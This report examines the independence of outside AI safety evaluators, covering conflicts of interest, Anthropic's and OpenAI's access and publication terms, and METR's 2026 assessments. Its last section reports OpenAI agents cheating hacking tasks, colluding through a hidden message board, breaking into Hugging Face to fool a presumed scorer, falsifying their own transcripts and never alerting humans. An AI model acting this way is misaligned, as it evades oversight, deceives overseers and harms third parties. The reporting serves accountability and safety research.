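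At the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, the prospect of an outside job seems, on the whole, to have gone with tougher enforcement by the agency's lawyers. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 of these lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how aggressive each case was by, for example, the share of losses the SEC recovered and whether the agency named the chief executive as a defendant.

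The difference probably depends on who a harsh finding hurts. A law firm loses nothing when an SEC lawyer wins a case against another firm's client, and it learns that the lawyer is good. A company that gets a low credit rating, however, pays more to borrow. Kempf (2020), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both effects among analysts at Moody's. Investment banks tended to hire the more accurate analysts, but those analysts were not more accurate about securities from the bank that later hired them.

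The prospect of a job at an AI company could make evaluators tougher or more lenient. A tough report on OpenAI might impress Anthropic's safety team, but an evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI might hesitate to write it. Because there are so few frontier companies, evaluators will often be examining a possible employer. A public record of where evaluators go next would let others compare their last judgements about a future employer with what colleagues concluded from the same evidence. METR is too small for this to produce reliable statistics, but readers could still check individual reports.

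### OpenAI's offer for Goodfire

Evaluation staff who own shares in a company they examine lose money if a critical report lowers the share price. A register of staff investments would show who has this conflict. The evaluator's investors can have a similar interest if the company it examines might buy the evaluator. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire, the start-up that now studies OpenAI's models during training.

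IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information, describes several approaches by OpenAI to Goodfire in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took part in the discussions. OpenAI was investigating incidents involving its models and wanted Goodfire's technology to understand the models' behaviour. A senior executive suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion or making some other commercial arrangement. The two companies did not agree on a sale. Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several AI developers.

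OpenAI's price for Goodfire was more than four times the company's February valuation of $1.25 billion, reported in SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026). An employee's 1% stake would have been worth $12.5 million at the February valuation and $50 million at OpenAI's price. The $37.5 million difference equals about 75 years of pay at METR's highest advertised salary.

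OpenAI made Goodfire one of its four embedded assessors that November. Its earlier bid seems to have been for Goodfire's technology, not its silence, but Goodfire's staff know that OpenAI could bid again. It is hard to predict which way this might bias their work, because a harsh public report might put OpenAI off, while a skilful diagnosis of a hidden fault might raise the price. Readers could judge the work better if both companies disclosed any talks about a sale. OpenAI could also promise not to bid during the assessment or for a fixed time afterwards.

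Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, owns a small part of Goodfire, one of OpenAI's evaluators. Anthropic joined Goodfire's $50 million funding round in 2025 (SVDaily, *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A*, 2025), and IT之家 puts its contribution at $1 million. The stake is probably too small to give Anthropic much influence, but it would make Goodfire an awkward choice to audit Anthropic.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) would rule out an investment like Anthropic's. Apollo charges companies a market price for evaluations but does not accept grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. The rule may not cover pooled grants, like the one Apollo received from the AI Safety Fund.

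### The case against METR

Critics have paid most attention to METR, especially since September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named it as an example of an evaluator that could check AI companies from inside. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it cannot, mainly because it is too close to Anthropic. Gyges accuses Amodei of bad faith, but much of the argument rests on facts that METR itself disclosed.

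METR acknowledged, in a report quoted by Gyges, that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also worked out of Constellation, a shared research centre that hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would normally have a conflict of interest, and that managers who control the accountant's career should also be free of such ties. METR's statement doesn't establish how close the ties are, or whether the staff who have them assess their friends' employers.

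An honest evaluator who is friends with a company's researchers may accept an explanation that a stranger would have checked. Shared beliefs can bias a whole field in the same way. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community, mostly outside universities. Many of the most prominent say Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings influenced their decision to join. People with that background may overrate the danger of losing control of AI and neglect more ordinary harms, or they may trust a company too much because its leaders share their fears. Experts from outside the field could catch either mistake by reviewing the same evidence.

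Gyges also argues that money links METR to Anthropic indirectly, through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient is a leading funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and several prominent METR employees once held prominent roles at Coefficient. METR has mostly ended its financial tie with Coefficient, but its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient had funded at RAND, a research organisation. Gyges suspects that Coefficient intended the money for METR but acknowledges having no proof.

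The donors' stake in Anthropic may be large. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved up to 0.8% of Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle. That would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. If a harsh report by METR lowered Anthropic's value by 1%, the stake would lose up to $77 million, slightly more than all the commitments METR announced in August.

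Moskovitz replied that the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring no personal benefit. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient. Protos did not check the Substack author Kevin Bass's wider allegation that this money pays for favourable safety reviews. METR's staff have only a weak incentive to favour Anthropic in any case, because a fall in Anthropic's value would affect them only if it led donors to give METR less. Moskovitz and Tuna also support work on AI safety because they worry about AI, so they may welcome an unfavourable finding.

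METR has other donors with links to Anthropic. It lists funding from Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded, and grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt also invested in that round.

Donors can influence an evaluator without asking for anything, since its leaders may avoid projects that they expect donors to dislike. Comparing how METR treats Anthropic with how it treats companies that its donors don't own could help detect this. METR has tried to defeat the agent-monitoring systems at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it reported new vulnerabilities at each. This rough comparison shows no sign of favouritism, though two exercises are too few to rule it out.

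### METR's reply

METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, or donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. It says funders have no say in its findings. METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report, as it did with its staff's social ties. Its conflict policy, quoted by Protos, commits it to seek "broad and independent funders".

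These rules answer the simplest accusation, that Anthropic pays METR for good reviews. They are stricter than the practice at AVERI, which has taken money from current employees of frontier AI companies. But METR's published rule on donations mentions only employees, so an investor such as Tallinn can still give. METR's public donor list gives no amounts and names neither RAND nor Coefficient, though it ends with "many others". METR also still relies on free tokens from the companies, which Gyges considers effectively payment.

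METR's repeated public criticism of Anthropic is better evidence of its independence than its rules are. But a critical finding can still be useful to a company. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Amodei had called for the industry to slow down while METR was doing the research. The finding was awkward for Anthropic, but the company was also about to go public, and investors may like fast progress. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

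Gyges makes a good case that METR would fail an accountant's test of independence, but does not show that METR's ties have changed any of its findings. The ties still matter because an auditor's conclusions are useful only if outsiders believe them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic.

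### What would the remedies cost?

Disclosure costs little and doesn't exclude anyone from the work. METR's general statement about social ties would be more useful if each report listed the number of its writers who had worked for the company, owned its shares or had a partner there. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public, which METR could easily afford. But disclosure doesn't remove bias, and readers have to guess how much to allow for it. Some ties are also impractical to list. The *Editorial standards and ethics* of Transformer, a publication that covers AI, require its journalists to disclose romantic and financial ties but not friendships.

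Recusal keeps people with ties to a company out of its assessment. Apollo Research recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company, and Transformer recuses reporters whose spouses work there. Recusal becomes harder as more staff have ties. If METR's 25 technical staff each had a tie to one of four companies, spread evenly, METR would lose about six people from any one company's assessment and have about 19 left. If most of them had close friends at all four companies, it would have almost nobody left. Recusal also does little good if the person with the conflict manages everyone else.

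Selling the shares (divestment) removes a financial conflict completely. Transformer bars its staff from owning AI funds or shares in individual companies they cover, but allows broad index funds. A similar rule would cost most evaluators little but could be very expensive for a former employee of an AI company. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and the seller gives up any later gains and may immediately owe a large tax bill. American law lets many federal officials defer the tax when they have to sell shares to avoid a conflict, but it doesn't let private evaluators do the same. Some of the best candidates might therefore prefer to stay at the AI company.

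Cooling-off periods are probably the most expensive remedy. A one-year ban on evaluators' staff joining any AI company would weaken their incentive to please a future employer. It would also make their confidential knowledge less useful to the new employer, which matters because KPMG once obtained its regulator's secret inspection plans through people it had hired from the regulator. If five of METR's technical staff left each year and METR paid each $350,000 to wait, the ban would cost $1.75 million a year.

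A one-year ban on staff leaving for the best-paid employers could harm METR more by deterring recruits than by adding expense. A young researcher may not want a job with that restriction, particularly in a field that changes every month. METR would also struggle to enforce the ban by contract, because California, where it is based, voids most agreements that stop people from working for an employer of their choice. Legislators would probably have to impose it.

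A narrower ban would deter fewer people. It could bar only people who led an assessment, and only from joining the company they assessed. An evaluator could also wait a year before assigning recruits from AI companies to examine their former employers. They could examine other companies in the meantime, but much of their inside knowledge would be out of date by the end of the year.

All these rules would be easier to apply if more experts had no ties to the AI companies. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years. These newcomers could add to the pool of evaluators, although some of their mentors work at those companies.

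## What do AI companies let evaluators see and publish?

Even an evaluator with no ties to a company can see and publish only what its contract allows. Most outside evaluations of frontier AI are voluntary, so the company can negotiate over which questions the evaluator asks, how long it has, whom it talks to and what its report contains. The company can also refuse to go ahead if it dislikes the evaluator's terms. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give up some of this power.

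### The promises of September 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on every frontier AI company to give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei wrote that they could do this "at the level of nuts and bolts" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*).

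Amodei argued that a company's own reports, however long, are no substitute for independent evaluation. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he said "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

Sam Altman replied on X that giving evaluators employee-like access was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Reuters reported that Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and that OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later.

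An employee who investigates risks can usually search internal messages, question colleagues in other teams and, when an unexpected clue turns up, check records that nobody had planned to show them. An outsider with employee-like access should be able to do most of this.

### How a contract can weaken an evaluator

A company can limit an evaluation before it begins by narrowing its scope. An evaluator allowed only to test whether a model deceives people may not learn whether staff switched off a safeguard. Its report could be entirely true and still leave readers with too good an opinion of the company.

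Too little time has a similar effect. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and then got only four days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Anthropic also gave Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

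With only a few days, evaluators can run tests they already have, but they have little time to design new ones for the model or investigate a strange result. They may miss a dangerous ability, or report one that a second run would have shown to be a fluke. The company therefore has something to gain from allowing more time.

A company that chooses which documents evaluators see and which staff they talk to can leave out an employee who opposed a release. If it also approves the evaluator's team, it can keep out a known critic. It may never need to reject anyone, because the evaluator might propose only people it expects the company to accept.

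Companies have varying degrees of control over what evaluators publish. For METR's risk report on early 2026, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose. A right to redact gives the company less control, because confidential material is included unless the company can justify removing it. Reuters saw one existing contract of the stricter kind, which can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The effect of such a clause depends on what counts as confidential. If that includes everything the evaluator learns inside the company, the company can in effect veto the report.

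Rules about redaction also don't cover evidence that the company never put in its report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says Anthropic had no specific redactions in the February risk report that it wanted METR to comment on. But the risk report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and a staff survey, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

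A company can also delay a report until after it releases the model, when the findings can no longer affect the release decision. And it can decline to renew the evaluator's contract. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal mandates would change this.

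### The dispute over publication in October

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October, within weeks of the September promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over publication. One person said Anthropic had become more flexible with some evaluators by 8 October. These sources were anonymous, but both companies' replies partly support them.

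Anthropic said that the description did not fit all its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But for new firms, presumably including Accenture's Faculty, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the firms learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

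The evaluators had already set out their minimum conditions in the September open letter. By the time of the Reuters report, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. They wanted financial independence, independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. According to Reuters, METR added proposals on 14 October, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

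Compromise is difficult because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Knowing how much computing power a training run used, for example, could help a rival copy the run, but it could also let outsiders check whether a company that has promised to slow down is doing so.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms that sort evaluators into three tiers. First-tier evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact parts of the report. Third-tier evaluators also get access similar to an employee's.

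Only METR's six-person team is in the third tier, with roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk. There are exceptions for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the neural networks).

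METR may publish on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices without the company's approval. Any redactions must fall into categories defined in advance, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they hid. This discourages unjustified redactions, because Anthropic can't stop METR from objecting publicly.

SecureBio is in the first tier, but Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review. Starting a new evaluator on a small job is reasonable, especially when the work involves secrets. But the evaluators with the least protection also have the most to gain from pleasing Anthropic, because Anthropic decides who moves up. If Anthropic published the requirements for moving up, such as passing a security inspection, evaluators would have less incentive to please it.

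### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four "embedded assessors" on 16 November for what it called a first phase. Depending on the task, the assessors may see training data, source code, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different stages of training).

**Apollo Research** has four months to assess OpenAI, and its access is limited to four agreed claims about subversion and to particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

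Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, according to Apollo's account of the rules, quoted by thezvi. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Readers may learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to judge how well the evidence supports it. By contrast, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default, so that others can repeat their work where feasible.

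Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from employees' statements. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, for example, Apollo could publish this only if it found independent proof, such as a log, or if OpenAI formally attested that it was true. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes. But to get the attestation, Apollo would have to take the engineer's statement to OpenAI, and with so few approved employees, OpenAI could often guess who had made it.

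**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can test versions of the model saved during the run, read records of what the model did, and set its own priorities within the run. METR had proposed a broad survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed work covers less. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two can agree on the scope.

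**Transluce** has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests. It can talk to researchers OpenAI has approved, but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both sides plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, when Transluce would also see how test results affect decisions to release a model.

**Goodfire** has the vaguest terms of the four, according to Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

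| Evaluator | Duration | Scope | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | One review at a time | A narrow question, such as one chapter of a risk report | Not specified | Anthropic must approve it |
| Anthropic, second tier | Not specified | More information than in the first tier | Not specified | No approval needed; evaluator can publicly dispute redactions |
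| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | "Ongoing", in Amodei's pledge | Risks, incidents and company practices | Much like a colleague's, with exceptions | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Four months | Four claims about subversion | Employees OpenAI selects | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, including evidence |
| OpenAI: METR | Not specified | One large training run; a second project is under discussion | Not specified | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
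| OpenAI: Transluce | Six weeks, perhaps eight more in 2027 | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Researchers OpenAI approves | As for METR, but nothing on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Not specified | Models' internal workings during training | Not specified | Some findings; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Many AI safety researchers said that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI staff's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which could discourage employees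 who have something to report. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also criticised the terms, and one, Tomek Korbak, called the promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet. The company said it expects to deepen these relationships and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

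Transluce has six weeks and Apollo has four months, far more than SecureBio's four days, and some of the material on offer is rarely available to outsiders. But the access is not employee-like in any ordinary sense. thezvi notes that none of the four projects addresses whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task Amodei gave to embedded evaluators.

The new agreements are also narrower in one respect than OpenAI's earlier practice. *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes OpenAI's independent lab work as "open-ended testing", in which outside teams used their own methods to reach a claim. Apollo now starts with four claims that both sides have agreed on. This makes the conclusions easier to interpret, but a serious problem outside those claims could go unexamined.

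### Why companies have real secrets to protect

Charnock and colleagues describe several ways that even confidential access for a few outsiders could do harm. An evaluator who studies the filters that block dangerous requests learns how to get around them. An evaluator given a version of the model without safeguards could use it to plan a cyberattack. The probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can also reveal details of its architecture.

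An evaluator that works with several companies, as METR now does with Anthropic and OpenAI, may also carry ideas between them without meaning to. Reuters reported that negotiators had discussed barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. If the rule applied to individuals, METR could send separate teams, though it would need more staff. If it applied to whole organisations, the public would lose one of the few groups able to compare the two companies.

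Most of these dangers have familiar remedies. A company can give evaluators accounts that expire automatically and limit each person to the files the task requires. It can let them test a model through an interface without giving them a copy, and have them read the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Non-disclosure agreements and background checks add legal protection, and logs show who opened which file. Setting this up takes staff time, so Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one employee to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten negotiations.

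They also suggest matching access to the danger a model might pose:

- For a minor update, evaluators might only send questions and read the answers, with basic information about the model.
- For a large jump in ability, they would also see some of the model's internal calculations and much more about its training and safeguards.
- For an exceptional advance, they would have full access to the model's internals, including the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information.

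Charnock and colleagues think these levels correspond to the three kinds of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice, which doesn't define them in detail. A company could still argue that its new model is only a minor update, so someone else would need to check that judgement.

### Evaluators have secrets too

If a company sees an evaluator's test questions, it can train its next model on them, and the model may then score well without being any safer. A company that knows only how the evaluator calculates a score can still work on raising that number and neglect what it was meant to measure.

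Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, compare the risk of AI companies cheating on evaluations to the Volkswagen scandal. The carmaker's software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. An AI company would find cheating easier, since it usually knows when a test is happening and runs the model on its own computers. It could also give the evaluator a different version of the model from the one its customers use.

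Bucknall and colleagues call the conflict a mutual privacy problem, and define it with sets. Let P<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs to know from the owner. Similarly, P<sub>E</sub> is what the evaluator wants to hide, and R<sub>M</sub> is what the owner needs to know about the evaluator. The problem arises when both pairs overlap:

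P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

Training data is an example of the first overlap. An evaluator may need it to tell whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or had seen a similar one, but the company may have commercial and legal reasons to hide it. The second overlap is less direct. The company needs to know that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and protecting the company's secrets. The obvious way to check is to watch the evaluator work, but that can expose the test questions, which the company doesn't strictly need to see.

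Many of the measures that protect a company also make it harder for evaluators to investigate without being watched. A company that logs every file an evaluator opens can also see which suspicion the evaluator is pursuing. Reuters reported that the companies had discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, which would make a frank interview with a worried engineer almost impossible. METR's third-tier access has the same weakness, because METR does the work on Anthropic's computers and Anthropic could in principle monitor it.

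Some companies promise certain customers not to keep records of their queries, but an evaluator may be unable to check whether a company keeps that promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore withheld their fully private questions from OpenAI's o3 model and tested it on a "semi-private" set, which would do less harm if it leaked.

Technical ways to protect both sides' secrets during an evaluation were still immature when Bucknall and colleagues wrote in 2025. A company could in principle use cryptography to prove that it isn't recording an evaluator's questions, but they knew of no work on this. Secure hardware can run a test so that neither side sees the other's secrets. In one demonstration, though, the hardware could run only a standard set of test questions, and the evaluator still learned the model's architecture.

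Simpler measures are available now. A company could give each version of a model a code that reveals nothing about the model's design, so that evaluators and customers could check that they had the same version. Until cryptography can guarantee the match, they would have to trust the company not to reuse the code for a different version. A neutral intermediary could also see the secrets of both the company and the evaluator, and tell each only what it needs to know. For example, it could keep the logs of METR's work and open them only if Anthropic had evidence of a leak. Companies would have to give up some control to the intermediary, and both sides would have to trust it.

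Evaluators might find more problems if they told companies more about their methods. After an early test by METR's predecessor, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a company can give evaluators more information about its model without learning their methods. Evaluators who keep their methods private may waste time rediscovering what the company already knows, but they stay more independent.

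Evaluators can ask for any of these protections now, but they have little power to insist. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making embedded evaluators one of five principles of AI legislation, which could give evaluators a legal right to access. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written requirement could give evaluators too much power and leave companies unable to protect their models. Legislators would also have to require evaluators to keep companies' secrets.

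## What have outside evaluations in 2026 found, and what limited them?

METR published three major assessments in 2026, all under voluntary agreements with the companies. The *Frontier Risk Report* examined how four companies used AI agents internally. METR and Redwood Research also reconstructed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and an autumn assessment measured how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

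| | Frontier Risk Report | Hugging Face investigation | Assessment at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | METR staff | Two from METR, one from Redwood Research | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people |
| Time | 16 February to 16 March | Six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August | 12 August to 29 October |
| Access | Each company's most capable internal models; non-public information about their use | About 1,300 agent transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries, nine researchers | Internal test scores, computing and staffing data, surveys, about 15 interviews |
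| Main conclusion | Agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", but not highly robust ones | About 1,200 agents secretly worked together, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before |
| Redactions | Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves | OpenAI limited direct quotation and removed some details of the main model | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

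### Four companies in a month

A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents that run on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. To judge the risk of one, METR asked what harmful actions the agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could take, whether they might attempt them, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it very hard to detect and shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months. In the attack on Hugging Face that July, hundreds of agents worked together for days without permission, though it wasn't quite a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

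The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. However, METR acknowledged that the exercise "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Until a company had approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave without anyone announcing that it had taken part, and a company with an embarrassing record would have had the most reason to do so.

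METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement calls. It objected to relatively few redactions, and left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant to its main findings. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' safety or capabilities, although being able to compare companies is one of the main advantages of evaluating several of them. A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

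### The attack on Hugging Face

After the attack, OpenAI needed outsiders too, because it had to explain how its own agents had broken into another company and few people would have trusted its account alone.

In early July 2026, OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Most of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, so an agent could pass those tasks only by cheating.

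METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents then began communicating, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Some that were looking for ways to cheat noticed traces of one another in a software library they all used. On 8 July, one of them turned part of the library into a message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Some agents coordinated the others, and one handed out hundreds of assignments.

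Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without completing their tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI had never implemented. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the supposed scorer worked so they could fool it. On 10 July, an agent found working login details exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon about 700 agents had joined the attack. Most of the activity stopped on 12 July, when many of the test runs ended.

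Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway to help the group. METR's search found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, later called the attack "a major warning shot" in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

### Two days that became six

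Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On 29 July they agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and had OpenAI meant to release them?
2. What instructions did the agents receive?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they collaborate?
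7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI had asked for the last question. The first six resemble questions METR had published the day before in a proposal for investigating such incidents. But the agreement left out several of the proposal's other questions, including how the behaviour had developed during training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problem. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not judge whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner.

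OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period between 26 June and 13 July. But it has said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the break-in to its own systems continued after 13 July.

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, all 1.2 million entries. They wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions.

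OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. To test whether their transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the break-in, covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

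OpenAI at first declined to assemble a broader set of transcripts because it would take too long. It then provided about 1,200, some of which the investigators already had, for a third visit on 15 and 16 August. When the investigators repeated their test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more.

The third visit changed the findings and made them more certain. The investigators discovered that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified parts of their own record, so that it showed one command when the agent had run another. All the examples they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out subtler cases. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, the public would probably not have learned from it that AI agents had tampered with the evidence.

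OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting the investigators back twice and handing over data that made the report more damaging. But the investigators had no right to return and no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't question the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and closed it to its own researchers too.

### AI agents analysing AI agents

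Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, and three people could not have read them all in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often managed teams of other agents. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and METR estimates that they used about $400,000 of free credits. By comparison, employing three people for the four weeks from the agreement to publication would cost about $107,000 at AVERI's budgeted rate of $464,000 per person per year.

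The agents produced more than 1,000 pages of analysis. The investigators ran 12 searches across the final set of transcripts, each for a particular kind of behaviour. For three of these searches, including one for attempts to evade security checks, they didn't have time to read and use much of the resulting analysis.

They also found serious mistakes in what they did read. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description, and the agent reviewing the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

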